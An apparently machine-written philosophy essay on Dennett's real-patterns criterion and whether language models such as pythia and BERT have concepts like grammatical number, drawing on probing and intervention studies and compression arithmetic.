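# Dennett's real patterns and whether language models have concepts

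## What is being claimed when a language model is said to have a concept?

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large ones. Researchers who look inside these programs often say that a model has a concept of, for example, plural nouns or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers disagree about what this means. One proposal builds on Daniel Dennett's 1991 argument that a pattern is real if describing it compresses the data and supports prediction. On this proposal, a model has a concept if saying so gives a compact and predictive description of what the model computes and does. Nothing more is required, which makes it fairly easy for a model to have a concept. Opponents reply that having a concept, or at least one that is about something, takes more than fitting a useful pattern.

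### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, describe how this works in pythia-70m, a small model whose internals anyone can inspect. Its vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, and "The" is number 510. For each token in the input, the model looks up a list of 512 numbers called the token's embedding. At this point, "keys" gets the same numbers in a sentence about pianos as in one about doors, because the embedding depends only on the token.

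The lists then pass through a stack of layers, six in pythia-70m. Each layer computes two adjustments for each token and adds them to that token's list. One comes from a small sub-network that handles each token separately. The other comes from attention, which scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from the relevant ones. Information moves between tokens only through attention, so any information about "keys" in the list for "cabinet" must have come through it.

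After the last layer, the model compares the final token's list with a stored list for every token in the vocabulary. The better a token's list matches, the higher the probability the model gives that token of coming next. Training on a great deal of text adjusts the numerical weights that govern all these steps until the predictions are good, without anyone writing in rules of grammar.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Pythia-1b, a larger relative of pythia-70m, has 16 layers. Even if we count only the list of 2,048 numbers it computes for each token after each layer, five tokens of text produce 163,840 activations.

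The fact that a language model was trained to predict tokens doesn't show that predicting tokens is all it does. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this inference the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. Their point doesn't establish that language models have concepts, and we still have to find out what a trained network does to arrive at its predictions.

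### Probes and directions

A person can't tell whether a sentence's subject is plural by looking at 163,840 activations, so researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read such properties from them. For grammatical number, they run thousands of sentences through the model, store the activations at a chosen layer and token, and label each sentence by whether its subject is singular or plural. The simplest kind of probe learns one weight for each activation and classifies a sentence by checking whether the weighted sum of its activations is above a threshold. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about grammatical number. Researchers disagree about how much more this shows.

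There is one weight for each activation, so the weights define a direction in the same space as the activations. Suppose there were only two activations instead of 2,048, with weights (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of zero. A sentence with activations (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 and counts as plural. A sentence with activations (−1, −2) scores −2.2 and counts as singular. The property lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and neither activation means "plural" on its own. Moving a point further in that direction makes it count more clearly as plural, and moving it at right angles leaves its score unchanged.

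Researchers can also use a direction to intervene on a network, which means changing chosen activations while it runs to see whether its output changes as predicted. For example, subtracting twice the score times the weights from the activations (2, 1) gives (−0.4, −2.2), a mirror image that scores −2 instead of 2. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tried this on BERT, an older model that fills in a blanked-out word instead of continuing a text. They trained a series of probes to find eight directions for whether the subject is singular or plural. Then, in the eighth layer, they moved the activations at every token along these directions, past the mirror image. BERT chose correctly between "is" and "are" in 91.7% of the test sentences before the change, and chose wrongly in 84.6% after it. When they moved the activations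 of words other than nouns and verbs along the same directions, BERT predicted those words as well as before, whereas moving them along eight random directions made its predictions much worse. The eight directions they found therefore seem to carry little information besides number.

Researchers have generalized such results into a conjecture called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that networks encode every feature they use as a direction, from a weak version, that they encode some features this way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle in which several language models arrange the days of the week. Other teams have found a direction for plurality. Lee and colleagues add that "plural is a direction" has no definite meaning until one specifies the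 model, the layer, the definition of "plural" and the test sentences.

### The keys to the cabinet

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) traces the standard test of grammatical number in language models to the psycholinguists Bock and Miller, who studied in 1991 how people continue openings like "The keys to the cabinet". The verb should be "are" because the subject is "keys". People say "is" by mistake more often when the noun just before the verb differs in number from the subject, as "cabinet" does here. Linguists call such a noun an attractor.

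In 2016 Tal Linzen and colleagues applied the test to neural networks. They fed Wikipedia sentences into a language model word by word and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two verb forms. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that the model did much worse than chance when there were four attractors between the subject and the verb.

Newer models do better, at least on easier material. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) gave pythia-1b pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and counted a pair as correct only if "is" got the higher probability after the singular subject and "are" after the plural one. The model got 94.8% of pairs right. Its remaining errors came with attractors of the opposite number, where people also make mistakes.

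Yao and colleagues then traced much of the route inside the model. Ten units at the token "keys" respond strongly to plural subjects. A single attention head in layer 13 carries the information to "cabinet", the token from which the model predicts the verb, and almost all of that head's effect on agreement is along one direction. Eight more units downstream adjust the probabilities of the verb forms. This route accounts for most of the behavior, and there is also a weaker second route.

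Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found something similar in six models, from the small GPT-2 to a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5. At the last token, singular and plural subjects separate along one axis. Flipping the activations along that axis after "The key next to the cabinets" cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

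Suppose a language model processes the text "The keys to the cabinet". A probe classifies the activations after "cabinet" as plural, and the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Does the model have the concept PLURAL? (Philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals.) PLURAL here means the grammatical category, which is different from the concept MORE THAN ONE. We say "the scissors are on the table" even when there is only one pair.

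### Three things "concept" can mean

The word "concept" has long been ambiguous. *The Ontology of Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2007) opens with the logician Gottlob Frege's 1892 remark that its sense is "sometimes psychological, sometimes logical", and sometimes perhaps a muddle of the two. The encyclopedia entry *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) sets out the main views of what concepts are.

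Most cognitive scientists hold that a concept is a mental representation, an inner item that stands for a category and combines with other such items into thoughts. The main argument for this view is that a stock of recombinable parts would explain how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts. In the example, the claim is that something in the activations stands for plurality. A probe that works is not enough to show this. According to Millière and Buckner, naturalistic theories of representation have converged on two conditions, that the inner state carries information about the category and that the system uses this information. They add that a genuine representation must be able to be wrong.

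Dennett objected to this picture long before language models existed. He pointed out that it can make perfect sense to say that a chess computer thinks it should get its queen out early, even though no item in its program has that content.

A second group of philosophers, many of them influenced by Wittgenstein, identify a concept with an ability. To have CAT is to be able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain conclusions about them. Michael Dummett argued that inner representations add nothing to such an account, since an inner symbol would itself have a meaning that needs explaining. His critics answer that abilities need explaining too, and that the best explanation will involve representations. For PLURAL, the relevant abilities would include not only making verbs agree with their subjects, as in choosing "are" over "is", but also choosing "these" over "this" and using "they"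 to refer to "the keys".

The remaining view takes concepts to be abstract objects, usually what Frege called senses, which are ways of presenting a thing that different people can share. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name one man under two senses, which is why it can be news to someone that Orwell was Blair. To have a concept is then to grasp a sense, but "grasp" is a metaphor, and defenders of the view have to explain what the relation is. Christopher Peacocke holds that the same concept can have different mental representations in different thinkers. By that standard, Schiffman's six models could share PLURAL with one another and with English speakers, however much their activations differ. Those who take concepts to be mental representations can say nearly the same by counting the different representations as instances of one type.

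Margolis and Laurence argue that the dispute over whether concepts are representations, abilities or senses is not just about words, because the parties also disagree about how to study minds. Giving each its own label (concept₁ for the representation, concept₂ for the ability, concept₃ for the sense) would not settle the dispute, since the same move would turn a dispute between two theories of moral goodness into one about the word "good". The labels are still useful for language models, because there is more direct evidence about some of these than others. Tests of verb choice provide evidence about abilities, and probes and interventions provide evidence about representations, but it is hard to name an experiment that would directly test whether a model grasps a sense.

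### Concepts and beliefs, vehicles and contents

Having a concept is different from believing something. Margolis and Laurence use the example of Sue, who believes that Dave is taller than Cathy. On the representational view, the parts of her belief include DAVE, CATHY and TALLER. The belief is true or false, but the concept TALLER is neither, and Sue would still have that concept if she changed her mind about Dave. A model could likewise have PLURAL without believing anything about keys. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, take a similar position on language models in general. They see strong evidence that the models contain representations but doubt that these amount to beliefs, partly because a model's answers shift with the wording of the question.

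A second distinction is between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the representation. The content is what the representation is about, so it determines when the representation is accurate. The printed word "keys" is a vehicle made of ink, and its content is keys. In the example, the vehicle might be the position of the activations after "cabinet" along a certain direction in a certain layer, and the content might be that the subject is plural. If that position falls on the plural side when the subject is "key", the representation is inaccurate, though the activations contain no numerical error.

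Researchers can find a vehicle without knowing its content. Solinsky and Pakhomov found several candidate vehicles in pythia-70m with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature is a direction or unit that researchers associate with some property. They call one kind of feature "plural noun", another "plural matrix subject" (the subject of the main clause) and a third "generate a plural verb". The first two labels describe the text so far, and the third describes what comes next. Features for the singular had weaker effects when changed, so the researchers suggested that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. If they are right, "the model has PLURAL" is better supported for pythia-70m than "the model has SINGULAR".

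### Answers on offer

People who accept every measurement above can still answer the question about PLURAL in quite different ways.

- Yes, plainly. Anyone would say it of a person who chose verbs this well, and the same everyday standard applies to the model. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a view in this spirit about whether language models answer questions, and extend it from there to beliefs and intentions.
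- Yes, because something inside the model stands for plurality. This answer depends on the activations, and the model's verbs alone could not establish it.
- Yes, if the attribution earns its place as a short description that predicts the model's activations and behavior. Nothing deeper is at stake. This is the answer that Dennett's account of patterns suggests.
- Partly. Having a concept comes in degrees, and a model that handles agreement but fails at other uses of the plural has some of it. A neighboring question is how far the model's concept resembles ours, and *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) leans towards finding the key properties of human concepts in language models.
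- No, but it is convenient to talk as if it did. Philosophers call this position fictionalism.
- No, and the talk is a mistake. The network has picked up which word forms tend to go together, and concepts belong to creatures that think.
- The question is empty. One can say what the probe reads, what the intervention changes and which verbs the model gets right, and after that there is nothing left for "has the concept" to be true or false about.

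## What makes a pattern real, according to Dennett?

The idea that a short, predictive description might be all there is to having a concept comes from Dennett's (1991) *Real Patterns*, which asked whether people's beliefs really exist. Most philosophers held that beliefs are either real, as viruses are, or figments, like banshees, that science will eventually drop. Dennett wanted a position in between, and he had been trying for years to reach it by comparing beliefs to centers of gravity.

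### Centers of gravity and lost socks

The Earth pulls on every part of the Moon, but for many calculations one can treat the whole pull as acting at a single point, the Moon's center of gravity. Nothing special has to be located at that point. Dennett compared beliefs to centers of gravity, and two critics objected for opposite reasons. Peter Smith thought centers of gravity were useful simplifications and strictly speaking false, whereas Fred Dretske thought they were perfectly real.

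Dennett answered that centers of gravity are abstract objects, and anyone can define as many abstract objects as they like. His example was "Dennett's lost sock center", the center of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he had ever lost. The definition is precise, and the point exists in whatever sense a center of gravity exists, but no science has any use for it. Centers of gravity deserve to be taken seriously because they help physicists describe real forces. Dennett left aside whether abstract objects exist in some deeper sense and asked whether beliefs are as real as electrons or centers of gravity.

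We attribute beliefs to people mainly to predict what they will do. If you throw a brick at someone, you can be fairly sure that he will duck, because you assume that he sees the brick, believes it will hit him, wants to avoid that, and will act rationally. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. In it, we predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In the physical stance, we would trace the light from the brick to the eye and the chemistry from the eye to the muscles, but nobody could finish the calculation in time. Between them is the design stance, in which we predict what a thing will do from what it is built to do. The design stance is enough for a thermostat. We could say that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, but that wouldn't help us predict anything beyond what we can predict from knowing that it turns on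 the heating below 18 degrees.

Prediction works only if there is some order to exploit. To explain what order is, Dennett used a much simpler case than people.

### Bar code in 900 dots

Dennett printed six frames, labeled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made all of them by printing ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, which gives five black bars with white gaps between them. Dennett called this pattern "bar code". The program also gave some of the dots the wrong color, which he called noise. Frame D has almost no noise. A quarter of the dots in frames A and C are noise, but the bars are still visible. Frame F has so much noise that nobody can see any bars.

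Dennett thought frame F does not contain the bar code pattern, even though the program started from that pattern. He held that a pattern, in the basic sense, is something that could be recognized, and he took seriously the apparent contradiction in "indiscernible pattern."

Dennett used information theory to make this precise. You can send any frame to someone else as a bit map, which uses one bit for each dot, black or white, and takes 900 bits. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself. Dennett used the opposite condition as his criterion. Data contain a real pattern if some description of them takes fewer bits than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Frame D meets this criterion because one can describe it as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88" and a few others.

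Giving each frame its own name saves nothing, because a coding system has to cope with any frame that might come up. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so the names would have to be up to 900 bits long. Sender and receiver could agree to call the six frames A to F, and the letter "F" would then pick out a whole frame, however noisy, but that code would not cover any other frame.

Picking out one of 900 positions takes log₂ 900 ≈ 9.8 bits, so each exception adds about that much to a frame's description. (The rule for the bars also takes some bits, which we can leave out for now.) Frame D has 1% noise, so listing its nine exceptions takes 88 bits, compared with 900 for the bit map. At 10% noise, listing the 90 exceptions takes 883 bits, and from 92 exceptions on, the list is longer than the bit map. Frames A and C each have 225 exceptions, which would take 2,208 bits to list. By this measure,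 they contain no bar code, though anyone can see the bars.

The trouble is that listing exceptions one at a time is wasteful. "Dots 7, 8 and 11" and "dots 11, 7 and 8" describe the same frame, but the list spends bits on telling them apart. With 90 exceptions, the order takes up about 459 of the 883 bits. A better code numbers all the possible sets of exceptions and sends only the number of the right set. If every dot has the same probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, the best code needs on average 900 × H(*p*) bits for the exceptions, where

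H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

| Noise | Wrong dots | Bits to list each one | Bits with the best code | Bits saved by the best code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 88 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 883 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,208 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,416 | 900 | 0 |

At 50% noise a dot is as likely to disagree with the bars as to agree with them, so knowing about the bars doesn't help. At 25% noise, knowing about the bars saves 170 bits, which is a net saving if the rule for the bars takes up less than that. Ordinary computer text uses eight bits per character, so 170 bits is about 21 characters, too few for an English sentence explaining the bars but enough for a compact notation for repeated runs.

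Actual compression programs show the same gradual decline. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces a figure by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse with six increasingly noisy images, each 65 KB before compression. They compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

### What the shortest description settles

Whether frame A contains bar code thus seems to depend on how one encodes the exceptions. Dennett's wording partly solves this problem. A pattern is real if any shorter description of the data exists, so the failure of one coding scheme doesn't prove that a pattern is absent.

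Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, define the Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols as the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The string has a pattern if that program is shorter than the string itself. The definition covers all possible programs, so whether a string has a pattern does not depend on which scheme someone happened to try.

The length of a program still depends on the language it is written in. Switching languages changes the shortest length by no more than a fixed number of bits, however long the data are. That difference hardly matters for a gigabyte of data, but it could for 900 dots. For example, a language could have a one-letter command that prints frame F, which would bring back the trick with the names. Suñé and Martínez, following earlier authors, answer that the bias is negligible if the reference machine, the basic computer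 that runs the programs, is small enough. This excludes languages with special commands for particular frames, but it doesn't settle whether a pattern is real when the saving is only a few bits.

Frame F raises a further difficulty because its noise came from a pseudo-random number generator, a short program that produces random-looking numbers from a starting value. If the generator, the starting value and the rule for the bars together take fewer than 900 bits, frame F has a description shorter than the bit map. Taken literally, Dennett's criterion then implies that frame F contains a real pattern, even though nobody looking at it could find one. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that a pattern must be a candidate for recognition, unless any computer with any amount of time can count as a recognizer. Dennett mentions in a footnote that such generators have short descriptions, but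 he doesn't apply the point to frame F.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest*, recommends a more practical measure. The description length of data under a particular rule is the number of bits needed to state the rule plus the number needed to correct its errors. His example is the string 0110111001101110, counting one bit for each error and nothing for the word "repeat". "Repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 bits to state and makes ten errors, for a total of 12 bits. "Repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 bits to state and makes two errors, for a total of 10. Copying out the string takes 16.

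The example also shows how much the savings depend on how errors are encoded. If the description must give the position of each error, at 4 bits for one of sixteen positions, it grows from 10 bits to 16 and saves nothing. A better rule than any of the three is to write 01101110 twice, which reproduces the string in 8 bits without corrections.

Even a perfect measure of complexity would show only how far the data can be compressed, not which regularities make the compression possible. Suñé and Martínez stress that scientists usually look for partial patterns. For example, biologists study stretches of DNA in which a certain pair of bases is unusually common, but the locations of these stretches aren't enough to reconstruct the genome. Suñé and Martínez propose an account of which partial patterns count as real.

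Whether a pattern is real doesn't depend on what a particular observer can see. Dennett pointed out that frame B would look like gibberish if converted into hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots, because groups of four don't line up with bars of ten. The pattern would still be there for creatures with other senses or interests. Knowledge also affects which patterns an observer can see. Expert chess players can remember a position from a real game at a glance, but they are much worse with randomly placed pieces.

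### Betting on the next dot

Dennett illustrated the same idea with an example about betting. Two people, Jones and Brown, bet on what the next dot will be. Jones uses bar code, knows that it often fails, and allows for this when choosing his odds. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise. His rule is more complicated but fails only 5% of the time. Brown tells Jones that his own pattern is the real one and that Jones's is only an appearance. Jones answers that if his pattern were an illusion, he would be broke.

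Suppose Jones's rule fails 25% of the time, and both men bet a dollar at even odds on each dot. Over a hundred bets, Jones wins 75 and loses 25, so he is $50 ahead, while Brown is $90 ahead. But Brown's predictions take more work. If Jones can place two hundred bets while Brown places a hundred, Jones makes $100 to Brown's $90. Neither man is wrong about the dots, and which rule is better depends on how much work the predictions take and how much is lost with each mistake.

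Betting and compression are closely related. Suppose that Jones bets half of his current money on each dot in a frame with 25% noise. On average his money grows by a factor of 2 to the power 0.189 with each bet, so it doubles about 170 times over 900 dots. The best code saved 170 bits on the same frame. The numbers match because each bit saved corresponds to one doubling for a gambler who stakes the right share of his money at even odds.

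People face the same choice between ease and accuracy in most of what they do. Engineers use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's because it is easier and the errors are tiny. Economists have assumed perfectly rational buyers and sellers with perfect information, and accepted much larger errors. Dennett thought evolution had made many of these choices for us. In a footnote, he borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt. An insect-eating bird has to track insects one at a time, but an anteater needs only to know roughly where the ants are.

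This makes a great many patterns real, and some philosophers think it makes too many. McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, points out that one can split any data set into any pattern plus a remainder of noise, in infinitely many ways. He argues that compression can't pick out the patterns that correspond to something in the world. If one pattern has a cause and another has none, one can alter the other causes that affect the data, and so change the noise, until the pattern without a cause gives the shorter description. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

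This is a serious objection to anyone who wants compression to reveal causes. Dennett's criterion only concerns whether particular data contain a pattern, and frame F already shows that a cause can be at work without leaving a pattern anybody could use. The criterion also doesn't imply that all patterns are real, because most arbitrary patterns save no bits. The remainder is as long as the original data, and the pattern has to be sent as well. McAllister is right, though, that anyone who adopts the criterion has to accept that the same regularity may be a real pattern in one set of data and not in another.

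### From cells to chess

The frames are still pictures, and beliefs are supposed to help predict what happens next, so Dennett's second example was the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Horton Conway. It is played on a grid of square cells, each on or off, and time moves forward in ticks. The state of a cell at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbors are on now. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on, and otherwise it will be off. Nothing in the game is random or hidden, so anyone with enough patience can work out the future of the grid exactly.

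Some shapes soon stand out. A square of four cells never changes. Three cells in a row turn into three in a column and back again. The glider, a shape of five cells, reappears after four ticks one cell further along a diagonal. Another shape, the eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks and repair itself.

To predict where a glider in the Game of Life will be after 400 ticks, someone applying the rule to a patch of 110 by 110 cells has to work out nearly five million new cell states. Someone who knows that a glider moves one cell diagonally every four ticks can divide 400 by 4 and predict that it will be 100 cells further along the diagonal. This prediction holds only if nothing gets in the glider's way, a condition that the rule for cells doesn't need. Accepting that condition lets us describe objects that move, even though the cells themselves stay in place.

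Mathematicians have proved that gliders and eaters can also be used to build a universal Turing machine, a simple kind of computer that can run any program. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimeter wide, the screen would be about three kilometers across, and the machine would look like a hazy glow from far enough away to see all of it.

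Dennett imagined a machine like this playing chess against itself. Someone who realizes that it is a computer can ignore the gliders and follow its symbols and internal states. If they also realize that it is playing chess, they can ignore those too and look for White's best move in the position. If they conclude that White will probably take the rook, they can translate that move back into gliders and predict the next stream to come out of the machine.

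Each more abstract description saves more computation because it ignores more differences that don't matter to its predictions. A glider is the same glider wherever it is on the grid, and a chess move is the same move whatever program chose it and however the gliders carry it out. Dennett compared working out White's likely move in one's head with following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, or roughly 10¹⁸ steps. The risk of error also grows, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine. For ordinary chess, Dennett estimated that the intentional stance usually rules out only about ninety percent of the legal moves, which would leave three out of thirty.

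"Real Patterns" doesn't separate two kinds of saving, one in bits and one in computation. On a grid of a thousand by a thousand cells, a bit map takes a million bits, while the position, phase and direction of a lone glider take 24. But the grid's first state and Conway's rule already give a complete and very short description of everything that will ever happen on it, without mentioning gliders or chess. The higher levels mostly add a way to predict what will happen without computing every tick. So if only length counts, Dennett's criterion doesn't quite capture his own best example. James Ladyman and Don Ross later changed the criterion for their own theory of real patterns. In the definition that McAllister quotes, they compare descriptions by logical depth, which is roughly how long the shortest program takes to run.

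Predicting the machine's chess also requires knowing which arrangement of cells counts as which move, and with a complicated enough dictionary one could read a chess game into almost any grid. Millhouse has therefore proposed a stricter test. In the Santa Fe Institute's summary, the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be.

### Order without a rule inside

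When people see a clean pattern through noise, they tend to assume a clean process produces it. That assumption is correct for the six frames, because the program contains the rule "ten black, ten white". The philosopher Jerry Fodor explained the success of everyday psychology in a similar way. He thought that beliefs are written in the brain in an inner code, and that our predictions reflect that code imperfectly.

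Dennett made another set of frames to show that this doesn't follow. In the first, he scattered black dots around five evenly spaced positions, thickly near each position and more thinly further away, which made blurry stripes without edges. Then he repeatedly picked three dots at random, one above another, and gave all three the color of the majority. If about 80% of the dots in a column are black, a vote among three of them comes out black roughly 90% of the time. Another round of voting raises this to about 97%. Columns that are mostly white become whiter in the same way. After enough votes the stripes have fairly sharp edges and the frame looks much like bar code, although the process contains no rule about ten black dots and ten white ones.

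A careful observer could still tell the two kinds of frame apart, because the voted edges fall one dot to the left or right more often. Dennett didn't dispute this, but he argued that it can be reasonable to ignore such differences and describe both frames as bar code, and that the success of this description doesn't reveal which process was at work. Natural selection often produces order of this sort. For example, the principles of aerodynamics explain the shape of a bird's wing, though they aren't written down anywhere in the bird. Beliefs might be like that too. Dennett and Paul Churchland suggested that beliefs seem sharply defined because we express them in words, which are separate units, even though the underlying processes aren't divided that way.

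Some readers of a draft of "Real Patterns" took Dennett to mean that beliefs don't cause anything. He replied with the example of a restaurant's "Free Lunch" sign, which will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The sign's meaning to passers-by predicts this difference far better than the color of its letters does. Dennett held that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a cause.

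### Five degrees of realism

Dennett arranged five philosophers by how real they took beliefs to be. He thought all of them accepted that everyday psychology predicts people remarkably well, but they disagreed about why.

Fodor is at one end, with what Dennett called "industrial-strength" realism. On this view, beliefs are real only if structures in the brain match them. Donald Davidson didn't require such structures. He located the pattern in what people say and do, and thought two different but equally good interpretations of a person are like Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for measuring the same temperature.

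Dennett called his position mild realism. It is close to Davidson's, except that Dennett thought two good interpretations could sometimes lead to different predictions, with no deeper fact about which one was right.

Richard Rorty held that the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder. Dennett answered that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a chart of that coast than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart represents the coast accurately. He argued that everyday psychology is similarly better than astrology, since nobody has become rich by betting on horoscopes, though people have by selling them.

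Churchland is at the other end. He admired the power of everyday psychology but expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people would stop thinking beliefs exist. Dennett agreed that neuroscience would explain some of what everyday psychology treats as noise. But he was willing to bet against Churchland, because a description that follows every neuron is nearly a bit map, and few people would give up a quick, usually reliable method for an extremely slow one.

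Dennett declined to classify his view as either realism or instrumentalism, on which beliefs are only a convenient way of talking, because he thought that "the view itself is clearer than either of the labels". Neither label fits his view well. An instrumentalist need not accept that there is anything in the world for belief talk to get right, but Dennett thought that the patterns are there whether or not anyone notices them. He also thought that the choice between patterns is sometimes up to the observer, while "realism" suggests that there is one correct account of what someone believes.

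*Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (Wallace, 2024) applies this middle position to physics, using the example of a small sealed box of fluid. A complete description in terms of atoms takes about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers and makes no reference to a fluid, while fluid dynamics describes the same box with a few smooth functions. Wallace calls the fluid a real pattern in the behavior of the atoms. He prefers this to saying, as an instrumentalist could, that only the atoms are real. Atoms are not fundamental either, and neither is any other entity in a well-tested theory, so the same reasoning would make everything science has described a fiction, including people.

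Wallace's "Dennett's Criterion" differs slightly from Dennett's 1991 test. For Wallace, a pattern is real if theories that include it are useful, above all because they explain things and predict reliably. For example, describing a million dots of bar code with 45% noise as a bar code with errors would still save about 7,000 bits, far more than it takes to state the rule, so the pattern easily passes the 1991 test. To meet Wallace's criterion, it would also have to be part of a theory that people have reason to use.

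## How does Dennett's test apply to concepts in a network?

Frame D contains a pattern, but it doesn't have the concept of a bar because it doesn't do anything. A language model responds to text, but Dennett's comparison between descriptions still applies and can define what it means for a network to have a concept. A network has concept C over a range of cases if a description of its activations and behavior that uses C is shorter than equally accurate descriptions that don't, and still predicts new cases from that range.

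### PLURAL in a thousand openings

Behavior alone is enough to illustrate the comparison. Suppose researchers give a model 1,000 openings like "The keys to the cabinet", using 100 nouns as subjects, each five times in the singular and five times in the plural. For each opening, they use one bit to record whether the model gives "is" or "are" the higher probability, so the full record takes 1,000 bits.

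Suppose also that the model's choice agrees with the subject 95% of the time. Anyone who has the openings and knows English can then rebuild the record from a rule and a code for the exceptions. The exceptions take 1,000 × H(0.05) ≈ 286 bits by the formula used for Dennett's frames. The rule might refer to plurals or to a list with one bit for each of the 200 noun forms. Each character of the rule takes eight bits.

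| Description | Rule | List of nouns | Record or exceptions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record itself | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| "look up the subject's verb in this list" | 312 | 200 | 286 | 798 |
| "are if the subject is plural, otherwise is" | 336 | 0 | 286 | 622 |

The rule that uses PLURAL takes 176 fewer bits than the list, and the gap grows with the vocabulary. With 2,000 nouns, the list would need 4,000 bits, while the rule would still need 336. The list also gives no prediction for a noun it doesn't include, such as "lanterns" in "The lanterns by the gate".

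The word "plural" gives a short description here only because the receiver already knows which English nouns are plural. A receiver who didn't would need an explanation, with extra entries for "children" and "mice", and that explanation might be longer than the list. So the comparison is fair only if both descriptions use the same language, fixed beforehand. Coining a new word for exactly the same nouns doesn't avoid the attribution, because the description would still use PLURAL under another name.

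### No further fact, and no fiction either

The real-patterns account is deflationary, meaning that it takes a deep-sounding claim to amount to something modest. If two researchers agree on every measurement, including the lengths of the competing descriptions and how well each predicts new cases, then on this account they can disagree only about where to draw the line in marginal cases. A realist about content holds that what a state represents doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation being useful, so the two researchers could agree on all the measurements and both be wrong about whether the model has the concept PLURAL.

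The deflationary account differs from fictionalism, though the two are easily confused. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) defends the view that people's dealings with chatbots are a form of make-believe. On this view, a chatbot's sentences literally mean nothing, but users learn things by pretending that they mean something. Similarly, a geography teacher can convey where Crotone is by saying that it is on the arch of the Italian boot, without anyone believing that Italy is a boot.

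A fictionalist holds that "the model has PLURAL" is literally false, however useful it is. On the real-patterns account, whether it is literally true depends on whether the pattern is there. It would be false of a model that produced "is" after every sentence opening, even if its users pretended otherwise.

Dennett helped to cause this confusion by calling his view of beliefs "instrumentalism". Stich recounts in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Dennett later regretted the word as "a tactical error", because he had always been a realist of a sort.

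### From beliefs to concepts

Dennett wrote about beliefs, and a belief alone doesn't predict behavior. Someone who sees a brick coming ducks only if he also wants to avoid it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief predicts its behavior, and apply it to AI systems. They point out that an agent's beliefs, desires and actions are related, so if one knows two of the three, one can often work out the third. An animal's desires are easy to guess, since most animals want to eat, flee or mate. Researchers are unsure of both a language model's desires and its beliefs. A chatbot's statements are also its only actions, so nobody can check what it says against what it does.

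Attributing a concept to a model avoids part of this trouble, because nobody has to guess what the model wants. According to The Decoder, David Chalmers separates research into a system's concepts, such as "cat" or "bridge", from research into its attitudes, such as "the bridge is red" or "I want to win". To attribute PLURAL to a model, it is enough that its engineers trained it to predict English text, in which verbs usually agree with their subjects. This reasoning is closer to Dennett's design stance than to the intentional stance.

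The standards also change. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief: its instances should mostly be true, they should fit together, the state should occur across different subject areas, and the system should use it to produce output. For PLURAL, the truth condition has to become one of correct application, meaning the state should indicate "plural" when the subject is plural. The conditions about range and use apply to concepts unchanged.

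### Behavior alone, or behavior and activations

The biggest change is that researchers with an open model can record every activation, change any of them and run the model again, whereas Dennett's interpreter only watches people from outside. This allows two versions of the definition. On the behavior-only version, a network has a concept C if attributing C to it gives a shorter, predictive description of its output. The activation-based version requires the same for its activations as well.

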